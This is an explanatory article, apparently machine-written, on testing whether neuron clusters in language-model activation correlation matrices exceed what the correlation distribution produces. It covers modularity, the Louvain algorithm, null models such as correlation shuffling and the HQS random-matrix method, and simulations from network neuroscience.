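# Testing whether clusters in neuron-activation matrices exceed what the correlation distribution produces

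## Activation matrices, clusters and the need for a comparison

An artificial neural network consists of many units, called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number for every input. In a language model, the inputs are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text. Researchers record these outputs, measure which neurons' outputs rise and fall together, and group the neurons accordingly. They often interpret the groups as modules, parts of the network that each perform a separate function.

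Neuroscientists have long done the same with brain recordings. In *Community detection in network neuroscience*, Betzel (2020) notes that they find such groups nearly everywhere they look, from worms to humans, and takes this as evidence that nervous systems are modular. But they would also find groups everywhere if the method returned groups for any data, so the groups need a comparison before anyone interprets them.

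### From activations to correlations

The analysis starts with an activation matrix, which is a table with N rows (one per neuron) and L columns (one per input or token). Here is a small invented example.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuron 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are both high on tokens 1 and 2. Neurons 3 and 4 are both high on tokens 1 and 4. The Pearson correlation puts a number between −1 and 1 on this kind of agreement:

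ρ_ij = Σ (x_it − mean_i)(x_jt − mean_j) / √[Σ (x_it − mean_i)² × Σ (x_jt − mean_j)²]

where x_it is the output of neuron i on token t and the sums run over tokens. Every neuron in the table averages 3. Subtracting that leaves 3, 1, −1, −3 for neuron 1 and 1, 3, −3, −1 for neuron 2. The products add up to 12, the squares add up to 20 for each neuron, and the correlation is 12/20 = 0.6. Doing this for every pair gives the correlation matrix, which is N by N:

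| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The correlation distribution is the collection of pairwise correlations, without information about which pair has which value. Here it is 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of about 0.107. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 such values, which researchers would normally plot as a histogram.

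An eigenvector of a correlation matrix is a set of weights, one per neuron, that the matrix only stretches or shrinks when it multiplies them. The eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If the squared weights add up to 1, it equals the variance of the weighted sum of the neurons, with each neuron rescaled to variance 1. In the example, the weight patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) both have eigenvalue 1.6, the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.8, and (1, −1, −1, 1) has 0. The last eigenvalue is 0 because neuron 1 minus neuron 2 minus neuron 3 plus neuron 4 is 0 on every token in the activation matrix. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to N.

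Variances cannot be negative, so a true correlation matrix has no negative eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. In *Introduction to correlation networks*, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) list all the conditions a correlation matrix must meet: symmetry, ones on the diagonal, entries between −1 and 1, and positive semidefiniteness. Any matrix that meets them is the correlation matrix of some possible data.

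This last condition is easy to break. Suppose we assign the same six values differently: 0.6 to the pairs 1–2 and 1–3, −0.2 to the pairs 2–3 and 1–4, and 0.2 to the pairs 2–4 and 3–4. Each entry looks reasonable, but the sum of the rescaled neurons with weights 5, −4, −4 and 1 would have a variance of −1.6, so no four neurons could produce this matrix.

### Modularity and the search for clusters

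A cluster is a group of neurons more correlated with one another than with the rest. In the example neurons 1 and 2 form one and neurons 3 and 4 another, which anyone can read off the table. With a thousand neurons nobody can, so researchers need a score for proposed divisions. The usual one is modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004 for networks of nodes and links. In the notation of McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, it comes to

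Q = Σ [ e(A)/m − (vol(A)/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the clusters A, m is the number of links in the network, e(A) is the number of links inside A, and vol(A) is the number of link ends at the nodes of A. So e(A)/m is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The squared term is roughly the share that would fall there if every node kept its number of links but the links landed at random.

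Correlations come in degrees and can be negative, so the score needs adapting. Masuda and colleagues give this version:

Q = (1/T) Σ (ρ_ij − e_ij), over all i and j in the same cluster

Here e_ij is the correlation expected under a null model (a recipe for random data, described below), and T is the sum of all entries of the correlation matrix, which only sets the scale. Suppose the null model in the example gives the average correlation, 0.2, for every pair, and 1 on the diagonal. The division into {1, 2} and {3, 4} then scores 4 × (0.6 − 0.2) / 6.4 = 0.25. Putting all four neurons together scores 0, and pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 scores −0.25.

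Many researchers drop negative correlations or take absolute values, but taking absolute values can put neurons that move in opposite directions into the same cluster. *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data* (2008) warns against mixing correlated and anti-correlated data in this way and extends modularity to signed links. Masuda and colleagues find the commonly used signed scores unsatisfactory because they treat positive and negative links as if they could be randomised separately, which correlations do not allow.

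Finding the division with the highest Q is hard because there are so many to search. Four neurons can be divided into clusters in 15 ways, ten in 115,975 and twenty in more than fifty trillion. Researchers therefore use approximate searches, most often the Louvain algorithm. As Betzel describes it, Louvain starts with every node in its own cluster. It visits the nodes in random order, calculates how Q would change if the node moved to each of the other clusters, and makes the move that raises Q most, if any does. When no single move raises Q, it collapses each cluster into one node and repeats the process on the smaller network.

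Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) showed in *From Louvain to Leiden* that Louvain can produce badly connected or even disconnected clusters. A node that leaves its cluster may have been the bridge between two halves of it, and once Louvain has collapsed the cluster, it cannot separate the halves. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Almost every pair in a full correlation matrix has a non-zero value, so disconnection is mostly a problem when weak correlations are deleted first. Their Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step, which can break each cluster into well-connected pieces before the collapse. Both algorithms make random choices, so two runs on the same matrix can produce different clusters.

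Even a search that always found the best division could miss small clusters. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that a separate piece of a network always stays whole in the best division if it has fewer than √(2m) links, where m is the number of links in the whole network. In a network of 5,000 links, that threshold is 100, so two dense groups of 45 links each, joined by a single link and otherwise unconnected, would come out as one cluster.

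### Why a raw Q means little

The search can return a Q of 0.49, on a scale that ends at 1, for a graph with no clusters, so that value alone is not good evidence of them. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, so there are no clusters to find. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance, a random division into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. The best division into seven typically puts about 36 in each group, which gives a Q of about 0.49. Any particular division is very unlikely to capture that many links, but there are so many possible divisions that one of them usually does.

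In large random graphs, the highest Q that arises by chance falls as the average number of links per node, d, increases. Guimerà and colleagues estimated that it scales as d^(−2/3), but McDiarmid and Skerman report a proof that the exponent is −1/2. They also report a recent upper bound of 3.06/√d that holds with high probability. A Q of 0.3 could therefore easily arise by chance in a graph with 4 links per node, but is very unlikely to in one with 1,000.

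Correlation matrices are dense and signed, so they are closer to the case in *The Asymptotic Distribution of Modularity in Weighted Signed Networks* (Ma and Barnett, 2020). Ma and Barnett filled symmetric matrices with independent normal random numbers and split the n nodes into two groups by the signs of the leading eigenvector. Their Q is on a different scale because it is the sum of the entries within the groups minus the sum of those between them. Divided by n, it is about 4√n/π for large n, or about 40 for 1,000 nodes. A split chosen before looking at the matrix would score about 0 ± 1.4, so nearly all of the 40 comes from choosing the split to fit the noise. Ma and Barnett caution that their formula becomes questionable for correlation matrices when the number of samples is comparable to the number of variables, so one cannot simply use it to get the chance value for an activation matrix.

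A fair comparison for the Q of the clusters is with the Q found by running the same search on random data, where the search can also benefit from chance patterns. Random divisions of the original matrix are too weak a comparison. McDiarmid and Skerman show that a random division of any network has a negative expected Q, so a division found by a search will beat it almost automatically.

### How a null model works

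A null model is a procedure for generating data or matrices that keep chosen properties of the real ones and are otherwise random. The researcher draws many samples from it, say 1,000, runs the same clustering algorithm on each and records the best Q. Researchers commonly report the result as a z score or a p value. The z score is the real Q minus the average of the random Qs, divided by their standard deviation. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* (Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) describes the p value as the proportion of random networks with a more extreme value than the real one. If none of 1,000 samples exceeds the real Q, the researcher can conclude only that p is probably below a few in a thousand.

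A z score can be large even when the clusters are weak. If the random Qs average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a real Q of 0.22 is ten standard deviations above that average but only slightly higher. Reporting the real Q and the average random Q alongside the z score helps show how small the difference is.

This procedure uses null models in two places, which causes confusion. Betzel distinguishes the null in the formula for Q from the null that researchers use afterwards to test whether the resulting Q is unusual. The first supplies the expected values e_ij and so influences which clusters the search finds. The two nulls can differ, so a researcher can subtract 0.2 from every correlation while searching and then test the result against a much more demanding set of random matrices.

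The meaning of a significant result depends on which properties of the data the null model preserves. *Null models in network neuroscience* (Váša and Mišić, 2022) places null models on a spectrum from liberal ones, which control for few properties of the real network, to conservative ones, which reproduce many. It also distinguishes randomisation, which scrambles the real data, from generative models, which build networks from scratch by a rule. The paper's accompanying software list (Váša, 2022) groups randomising tools by whether they scramble links, nodes, time series or correlation matrices. Correlation matrices need their own tools because they must be positive semidefinite, and swapping links, the standard method for ordinary networks, does not enforce this constraint.

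If the real Q exceeds what a liberal null produces, the data contain structure beyond the few properties the null preserves, but that structure may be uninteresting. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* estimates that over a decade more than three thousand studies had a related problem, in which a supposedly new finding restates known facts because the benchmark did not include them.

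### What "the correlations alone" can mean

The test for clusters of neurons is whether the search finds a higher Q in the real correlation matrix than in random correlation matrices with the same correlation distribution.

The null model has to preserve the distribution of correlations, either by keeping the values themselves or some summary of them, while randomising which pairs of neurons they belong to. If it kept the correlation of every pair, each random sample would have the real correlation matrix. The clustering algorithm uses only that matrix, so it would find the same clusters with the same Q each time, and the test could never come out positive.

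In the question of whether clusters go beyond "the correlations alone", the quoted phrase can mean any of three things. One is the mean and variance of the correlation values, which are 0.2 and 0.107 in the example. The Hirschberger-Qi-Steuer algorithm (the HQS null) draws random covariance matrices that match these two numbers on average.

Another option is to keep the full set of correlation values. *Cocoa bean fingerprinting via correlation networks* shuffles the correlations among the pairs to make 100 random networks, then compares the real network with their mean and standard deviation. This keeps the distribution exactly the same, but the shuffled tables are often impossible, like the rearranged one above, and the problem grows with N. Real correlations constrain one another (if a neuron correlates strongly with two others, those two must correlate to some extent as well). Shuffling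 does not preserve these constraints, so it can make ordinary clusters look surprising.

The last is each neuron's strength, the network-science term for the sum of its correlations with all the others. All four neurons in the example have a strength of 0.6. The rearranged table contains the same six values, but the strengths become 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, so keeping the distribution of correlations does not keep the strengths.

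The answer can depend on how the question is read. In a large layer, for example, a single shared signal might drive half the neurons strongly and half weakly, giving correlations of 0.64 between two strongly driven neurons, 0.08 between a strong and a weak one, and 0.01 between two weak ones. The average is about 0.2, and a search that uses 0.2 as the expected correlation for every pair will group the strongly driven neurons into a cluster. Random matrices with the same mean and variance contain no such block, so the cluster would very likely pass as significant against them, and it would pass easily against shuffled values. A null model that keeps every neuron's strength reproduces the whole pattern almost exactly, so the cluster does not exceed what that model produces.

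## Why correlation by itself produces clusters

If neuron X correlates strongly with neuron Y, and Y with Z, then X and Z usually correlate as well, even when they have nothing in common except Y. Three strong correlations among three neurons form a triangle, and clusters contain many triangles. A correlation matrix therefore tends to look more clustered than a table of the same values shuffled at random, and the difference grows as the correlations get stronger.

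### How two correlations limit a third

Each neuron's row of the activation matrix becomes a vector of length 1 when we subtract its mean and rescale it so that its squared entries add up to 1. The vector has one dimension per token. The correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Neurons 1 and 2 in the earlier four-neuron example correlate at 0.6, so their vectors are about 53 degrees apart.

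Let α be the angle between X and Y, and β the angle between Y and Z. The angle between X and Z is at most α + β, so its cosine is at least cos(α + β), which equals cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Putting the correlations back in gives the transitivity bound:

ρ_XZ ≥ ρ_XY ρ_YZ − √[(1 − ρ_XY²)(1 − ρ_YZ²)]

Novelli and Lizier (2021), in *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, credit this bound to a 2001 paper by Langford, Schwertman and Owens. If two variables each have a correlation of at least t with Y, for some positive t, their correlation with each other is at least 2t² − 1. This minimum is −0.5 for t = 0.5, 0 for t = 0.707, 0.28 for t = 0.8 and 0.62 for t = 0.9. It is lower than t unless t = 1, so two strong but imperfect correlations don't guarantee a third that is equally strong.

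The upper limit has a plus sign in place of the minus, and the product ρ_XY ρ_YZ lies halfway between the two limits. With two correlations of 0.6, the third can be anything from −0.28 to 1, and the midpoint is 0.36. The third correlation equals the product when X and Z are related only through Y. *Clustering Coefficients for Correlation Networks* (2018) treats the product as the default and counts only departures from it as evidence of a further connection. So when the first two correlations are positive, the third tends to be positive too, even when they are much too weak for the lower bound to require it. Masuda and colleagues similarly point out that the bound is usually loose, and that the third correlation tends to lie above it when the first two are positive.

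A table can meet the bound for every three neurons and still not be a correlation matrix. The rearranged four-neuron table in the previous section, which no data could produce, meets it for all four possible triples. For example, neuron 1 correlates at 0.6 with both 2 and 3, so the correlation between 2 and 3 must be at least −0.28, and the table has −0.2. The contradiction appears only when one considers all four neurons together. A layer of a thousand neurons has constraints on groups of every size, and positive semidefiniteness covers them all.

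### Six neurons with the same correlation distribution

Six neurons form fifteen pairs. Suppose six of those pairs correlate at r and the other nine at 0. Here are three ways to arrange the six correlated pairs. Q is Newman and Girvan's modularity, with each correlated pair counted as a link.

| Arrangement | Triangles | Best Q | Possible when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate groups of three | 2 | 0.5 | r is at most 1 |
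| One ring of six | 0 | 1/6 | r is at most 0.5 |
| One group of four, two neurons alone | 4 | 0 | r is at most 1 |

In the first arrangement, each group contains half of the links and half of the link ends, so Q is 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5. Cutting the ring into two arcs of three leaves two of the six links inside each arc, so Q is 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6, and no other cut does better. The group of four has the most triangles but a Q of 0, because all the links are in one group. Tight clusters must contain triangles, but a high Q also requires more than one cluster.

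The ring is impossible above r = 0.5. If the neurons have weights of 1 and −1 alternately around the ring, the variance of the weighted sum of all six is 6 − 12r, which would be negative. Above r = 0.707, the transitivity bound requires two neurons that both correlate at r with a third to have a positive correlation with each other. The only positive value available is r, so every chain of three must close into a triangle, and only fully connected groups are possible. Six correlated pairs must therefore form either two groups of three or one group of four.

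There are 5,005 ways to choose which six of the fifteen pairs correlate. At r = 0.4 (and at any positive r up to 1/√6, about 0.408), all of them give valid correlation matrices. Only 10 consist of two triangles, so an arrangement picked at random has a Q of 0.5 about 0.2% of the time. When r is above 0.707, only 25 arrangements are valid: the 10 with two triangles and 15 with a group of four. A random pick from these has a Q of 0.5 in 40% of cases. A researcher who shuffled the values without checking validity would report p = 0.002 for both the weak and the strong correlations, although the correct value for the strong ones is 0.4.

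Strong correlations therefore force some clustering, while weak ones do not determine how much occurs. The effect is more gradual in real correlation matrices, where values vary continuously instead of being only 0 or r. Among three neurons, for example, one correlation can be positive but much weaker than the other two.

### What the mean and variance of the correlations determine

The effective dimension is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and it measures roughly how many independent directions the activity uses. It depends on the correlation distribution only through the mean m and variance v. The eigenvalues add up to N, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses the same step to write this quantity, there called the participation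 ratio, in terms of matrix entries. The diagonal contributes N ones. The other N(N − 1) entries have an average square of m² + v. So

effective dimension = N² / [N + N(N − 1)(m² + v)] = N / [1 + (N − 1)(m² + v)]

*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) calculates the dimension of recorded neural activity when all correlations are equal, and approximates it when the correlations come from a distribution with a given mean and variance. The second result is approximate because the neurons' variances also differ. The formula is exact for a correlation matrix, where every variance is 1.

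If the correlations among 1,000 neurons have mean m = 0.1 and variance v = 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2), then m² + v is 0.05 and the effective dimension is about 19.6. With 10,000 neurons it would still be just under 20, because the effective dimension can never exceed 1/(m² + v). Moderate correlations are therefore enough to confine a very large layer to a few dozen directions.

The effective dimension does not depend on the number of triangles. At r = 0.4 it is 6/1.32, or about 4.5, for all three six-neuron arrangements, because they contain the same fifteen pairwise correlations. The sum of the cubed eigenvalues differs between them, because each triangle adds 0.384 to a base of 11.76. It is 11.76 for the ring, 12.53 for the two groups of three and 13.30 for the group of four. In general, this sum depends on the product of the correlations around every triple of neurons, which a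 histogram of pairwise values does not determine.

### Neurons as points on a sphere

The tips of the arrows all lie on a sphere, because every arrow has length 1. The effective dimension gives a rough idea of how many dimensions that sphere has. Points scattered evenly over a sphere in D dimensions have correlations with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/D, so for a large number of points the formula gives back D. (If the mean correlation is well above 0, the points lean towards one side of the sphere, so this picture is then only approximate.)

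On such a sphere, the correlation between X and Y contains no information about the correlation between Y and Z, but the three correlations among X, Y and Z still depend on one another. Their product averages 1/D², whereas the product of three independent values with a mean of 0 would average 0. A typical correlation is about 1/√D, so the average product is about 1/√D of a typical correlation cubed, or 10% of it in 100 dimensions and 1% in 10,000.

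The effect is largest in two dimensions, where the sphere is a circle. If every pair of neurons within a certain angle of each other is linked, and this links at most two thirds of all pairs, then two neurons linked to the same neuron have a 75% chance of being linked to each other. In a random graph that links 10% of pairs, the chance would be 10%.

A circle of neurons can also produce a high Q without containing any clusters. If 100 neurons output sine waves, each shifted by 3.6 degrees from the one before, linking the pairs that correlate above 0.94 gives every neuron ten links, five on each side. Cutting the circle into five arcs of 20 neurons keeps 85% of the links inside the arcs, for a Q of 0.65. But the first arc could start at any neuron and Q would be the same, so the boundaries are arbitrary.

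The effect weakens as the number of dimensions grows, and mathematicians have worked out how many dimensions make it undetectable. They compare a graph made by linking nearby points on a sphere with an ordinary random graph. The detection threshold is the highest dimension at which any statistical test can still distinguish the two (*Resolution of the Detection Threshold Conjecture for Random Geometric Graphs*, 2026). For n points and a fixed share of linked pairs, the threshold is about n³ dimensions, and an efficient test exists below it (*Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis*, 2016). *Testing for high-dimensional geometry in random graphs* (2014) derives a lower bound on the number of triangles that the points on a sphere should produce.

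For 1,000 neurons, n³ is a billion. Independent neurons with normally distributed outputs are points on a sphere with one dimension fewer than the number of tokens, so it would take on the order of a billion independent tokens before their thresholded correlations became indistinguishable from a random graph. With a million independent tokens, the surplus would be detectable but too small to produce convincing clusters on its own.

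### Simulations with random connections

Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012), in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, showed that networks built from correlations are inherently more clustered than random networks. Novelli and Lizier report that this was true even for independent processes, and that the correlations between a node's neighbours were in practice much higher than the transitivity bound requires. This fits the geometry above, where the general tendency towards the product matters more than the guaranteed minimum.

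Zalesky and colleagues found that networks built from partial correlations are, by contrast, less clustered than random ones. A partial correlation measures how two units vary together once the linear influence of all the others has been removed. Three neurons can all correlate at 0.9, but their three partial correlations cannot all exceed 0.5, because the third neuron partly explains each pair's correlation. The bias therefore comes from the choice of measure and can reverse when a different measure is applied to the same data.

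Noise in short recordings cannot fully explain the clusters either. In *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012) simulated a first-order autoregressive process, in which each unit's value depends on its own previous value, the previous values of the units coupled to it, and fresh noise. They coupled the units at random, so the wiring had no clusters. They then correlated the units' activity, linked the most strongly correlated pairs, and calculated the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over all nodes.

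One run had 100 units, 300 time steps and couplings between about 10% of pairs. The clustering coefficient was 0.108 for the wiring and 0.236 for a correlation network with the same number of links. The average path between two nodes was only slightly longer in the correlation network, at 2.31 steps compared with 2.16 in the wiring. Dividing the ratio of the clustering coefficients by the ratio of the path lengths gives a small-world index of 2.04. Researchers often interpret a value clearly above 1 as a sign of special organisation.

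In their main study, Hlinka and colleagues calculated the correlations from an exact formula, as if they had infinitely long recordings. They tried networks of 50, 200 and 500 units, with 20 random wirings for each combination of settings. In the vast majority of settings, the index exceeded 1 for all 20 wirings, and it sometimes reached the hundreds. It stayed close to 1 mainly when the wiring was very sparse and the correlation network had exactly as many links as the wiring. In that case, the threshold keeps the correlations between directly coupled units, which are the strongest, and drops the indirect ones. But researchers rarely know how dense the wiring is in real data, and if couplings also vary in strength, some indirect correlations will be stronger than some direct ones.

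They also compared the correlation networks with random networks in which every node keeps its number of links. The excess clustering was smaller in this comparison but did not disappear. A few highly connected nodes therefore explain part of the effect, and the rest comes from how correlations constrain one another.

The team later applied the same idea to brain scans in *Small-world property of functional connectivity revisited* (Hlinka, Hartman and colleagues, 2017). They used ten-minute recordings of 84 healthy volunteers at rest, with each brain divided into 90 regions. They linked the 20% of pairs with the highest correlations and found an average small-world index of 2.33. An autoregressive model fitted to each recording gave 2.32. When they randomly scrambled the couplings in the fitted model, the index was still 2.18, so nearly 90% of the excess over 1 remained without the brain's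 actual pattern of connections. The remaining difference was small but statistically significant. The result also held when the brain was divided into 200 regions, but did not fully carry over to other measures of dependence.

This is strong evidence against interpreting a high small-world index as a discovery about the brain. It is weaker evidence about clusters, because the index measures triangles and path lengths, and the six-neuron example shows that triangles and Q do not always rise and fall together. It also doesn't address which regions belong together, since a scrambled model could have an equally high index with completely different groups.

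Correlation can also make real clusters harder to see. Novelli and Lizier simulated 100 nodes in five groups of 20, and gradually moved links from within groups to between them. They then inferred the networks from the nodes' activity using mutual information, which in these linear simulations is equivalent to the size of the correlation. The Q of the true division was often too low, especially in shorter recordings and with a moderate number of links between groups. This happened because indirect correlations created spurious links across groups as well as within them. Transitivity therefore inflates the number of triangles fairly reliably, but whether it raises or lowers Q depends on where the extra links fall.

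### Autocorrelation and thresholding

Two common features of the data and its processing make the problem worse. One is autocorrelation, the tendency of a signal to resemble itself from one moment to the next. Bialonski, Wendler and Lehnertz (2011), in *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks with Tailored Random Networks*, generated independent random series and smoothed each with a moving average over M time points. They found that smoothing raises the variance of the correlations by a factor of about 2M/3 + 1/(3M), just as a shorter recording would. By that formula, 500 time points smoothed over windows of 10 are equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and with windows of 50 they are equivalent to 15. Smoothing therefore places the same number of points on a sphere with fewer effective dimensions.

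When about 10% of pairs were linked, some of these networks had more than twice the clustering of a random graph, even though the series were independent. The bias did not depend on the number of series, though longer recordings would have reduced it, because the excess clustering of independent series disappears as their length goes to infinity. But in the randomly coupled systems that Hlinka and colleagues studied, the excess remains however long the recording is.

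Text could have the same problem. If a neuron responds to the topic or language of a passage, its outputs on neighbouring tokens will be similar. If those outputs behaved like a moving average over 50 tokens, correlations estimated from a million tokens would be about as noisy as correlations estimated from 30,000 independent ones.

Areshenkoff (2018), in *Spurious modular structure in functional brain networks*, simulated 250 datasets, each with 150 independent white-noise signals of 100 time points. Areshenkoff removed the fast fluctuations, as researchers do with brain scans, using cutoffs from 0.175 Hz down to 0.025 Hz, and linked the 30% of pairs with the highest correlations. At the lowest cutoff, the networks had more than twice as many triangles for the same number of links. The Louvain algorithm, a standard clustering method, found substantial modularity and a fairly small number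 of clusters, much as it does in real brain networks.

A signal smoothed so heavily that it is almost a straight line over the whole recording can only rise or fall. Any two rising signals then correlate at nearly 1, as do any two falling ones, while a rising and a falling signal correlate at nearly −1. Noise smoothed this way therefore forms two perfectly separated clusters. Milder smoothing also raises the false positive rate of tests of single correlations. At a cutoff of 0.175 Hz, the rate was more than 20% for a test designed to keep it at 5%.

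Thresholding is the other step that makes the problem worse. It deletes the weaker correlations and often treats the rest as equal. As Areshenkoff points out, this removes the links least likely to be part of a triangle. It also lowers the benchmark, because a random graph with fewer links has a lower clustering coefficient. On the circle, two neighbours of a neuron are neighbours of each other 75% of the time, whether the researcher keeps half of the pairs or a tenth. That is 1.5 times the random value when half are kept and 7.5 times when a tenth are kept. Hlinka and colleagues likewise found that the small-world index generally rose as they kept fewer links.

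Keeping all the correlations avoids this distortion, but the correlations still depend on one another. Even when neurons are independent, a finite number of tokens spreads the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix around 1, as the Marchenko-Pastur law describes.

One response is to compare the data with independent signals that have the same length and autocorrelation, as Bialonski and colleagues propose. Hlinka and colleagues object that real data can exceed this null model just because some of the signals depend on one another. Random wiring would be enough to create such dependence, so a positive result would not be evidence of any particular organisation. Zalesky and colleagues recommend null networks that reproduce the structure that correlation itself creates. Hosseini and Kesler (2013) report in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* that Zalesky and colleagues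 generate these networks with the HQS null.

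## Random matrices with the same correlation distribution

Shuffling the correlations among neuron pairs preserves their histogram exactly, but for a layer of realistic size the result is almost never a valid correlation matrix. The HQS algorithm always produces a valid one, but it matches only the mean and variance of the correlations.

### Shuffling the correlations

*Cocoa bean fingerprinting via correlation networks* is a published example of shuffling. The researchers correlated the chemical profiles of 140 cocoa samples from eight countries, linked the pairs whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and calculated the share of links that joined samples from the same country. Up to a threshold of about 0.5, this share was close to its average across 100 shuffled networks. At higher thresholds, it rose quickly towards 1.

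Shuffling the links separately works reasonably well for that question. Shuffling the country labels and leaving the correlations in place would have given the same average. But the error bars are probably too small, because relabeling one sample affects all of its links at once, and shuffling the links separately doesn't account for this.

A search for clusters depends much more on how the correlations fit together. Suppose the correlations among 1,000 neurons have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric N × N matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation s range from about −2s√N to 2s√N, which here is −6.3 to 6.3. Shuffled correlations behave in nearly the same way, except that their positive mean adds one large eigenvalue and the 1s on the diagonal shift the rest up by 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore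 about 0.95 − 6.32, or −5.4, and roughly 400 of the 1,000 are negative, which is impossible for a correlation matrix computed from data.

A large shuffled table is generally a valid correlation matrix only if the standard deviation of the correlations is below about (1 − m)/(2√N), where m is their mean and N is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons and a mean of 0.05, the limit is 0.015. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.10, shuffled tables stop being valid at about 23 neurons.

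Hirschberger, Qi and Steuer (2007), in *Randomly generating portfolio-selection covariance matrices with specified distributional characteristics*, had the same problem when they filled 50 by 50 tables with random covariances similar to those of stock returns. None of their 800 tables was valid. They also measured the largest valid block starting from the top left corner of each table. Its average size ranged from 6.5 to 35.5 rows across 20 settings. The most favourable setting corresponds to correlations with a mean of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, for which the formula above gives a limit of about 41 rows.

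The Louvain algorithm needs only a table of numbers, so it runs on an invalid table without any warning, and the problem is easy to miss. Setting the negative eigenvalues to 0 and rescaling the diagonal to 1 makes the 1,000-neuron table valid but cuts the standard deviation of the correlations from 0.10 to less than 0.04, so the null no longer has the distribution it was supposed to keep. *Organization and hierarchy of the human functional brain network* mentions the need for such adjustments as a reason to avoid reshuffling, and instead randomises the matrix in a way that keeps its eigenvalues.

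Shuffled tables also contain too few triangles. In the example, the product of the three correlations among a random triple of neurons averages 0.05³, or 0.000125. In valid random matrices from the HQS algorithm, with the same mean and standard deviation, it averages about 0.0003. Excluding the eigenvalue produced by the positive mean, the largest eigenvalue is about 7.3 in the shuffled table and about 16.5 in an HQS matrix. Large eigenvalues correspond to many neurons varying together, which is the pattern a cluster search is meant to detect. An HQS matrix has no built-in clusters, but a researcher who tested one against shuffled versions of itself would probably conclude that it had some.

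### How the HQS algorithm works

Hirschberger and colleagues work in finance, where researchers use covariance matrices to choose stock portfolios. They wanted an unlimited supply of realistic matrices for testing portfolio software. They fill a matrix with random numbers and multiply it by its transpose, which always gives a positive semidefinite matrix. They choose the distribution of the random numbers so that the product's entries have the right mean and variance.

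The algorithm takes three numbers from the real matrix: the mean d of the diagonal entries, and the mean e and variance v of the off-diagonal entries. For a correlation matrix, d is 1, and e and v are the mean and variance of the correlations. The steps below use the 1,000-neuron example, where e = 0.05 and v = 0.01.

1. Calculate the number of hidden dimensions, D = (d² − e²)/v, and round it down, but use at least 2. Here (1 − 0.0025)/0.01 = 99.75, so D = 99.
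2. Draw a table of N × D independent normal random numbers with mean √(e/D) and variance √(e²/D² + v/D) − e/D. Here the table is 1,000 by 99, with a mean of 0.0225 and a variance of 0.00956.
3. Multiply the table by its transpose. Entry (i, j) of the result is Σ_ij = x_i1 x_j1 + x_i2 x_j2 + … + x_iD x_jD, where x_ik is the number in row i and column k.
4. Divide each Σ_ij by √(Σ_ii Σ_jj), which puts ones on the diagonal and turns the covariances into correlations.

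The formulas for a, b and D in the steps above come from solving three equations, where a is the mean of the random numbers and b is their variance. Each off-diagonal entry is the sum of D products of two independent numbers. Each product has mean a² and variance b² + 2a²b, so the entry has the right mean if Da² = e and the right variance if D(b² + 2a²b) = v. Each diagonal entry is the sum of D squares, so its mean is D(a² + b), which must equal d.

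Published versions round D differently. Hirschberger and colleagues round to the nearest whole number, which gives 100 here. *Clustering Coefficients for Correlation Networks* rounds down, as above. The difference is negligible with a hundred dimensions but can matter with a handful. For example, correlations with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 give D = 5.69. Using 5 makes the average correlation in the random matrices about 4% too high, and using 6 makes it about 4% too low. Researchers can check for this error by comparing the mean and variance of the correlations in the random matrices with those in the real ones.

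Step 2 takes the square root of the mean correlation m, so m must not be negative. This is rarely a problem for a large layer. The sum of the N rescaled neurons has variance N + N(N − 1)m, which can't be negative, so m is never below −1/(N − 1). With 1,000 neurons, that bound is about −0.001, and replacing a slightly negative m with 0 makes almost no difference.

When the mean correlation is 0, the algorithm is the same as correlating independent white-noise signals, typically short ones, as Masuda, Kojaku and Sano (2018) point out in *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength*. For activation matrices, this means the null treats the neurons as unrelated and recorded on only D tokens. If the correlations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10, D is 100, even if the researcher recorded a million tokens. This is the earlier picture of points scattered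 over a sphere in D dimensions.

Generating the random matrices takes little time. In 2007, Hirschberger and colleagues generated a covariance matrix for 1,000 stocks in about half a second on a laptop. Clustering a thousand such matrices is likely to take much longer than generating them.

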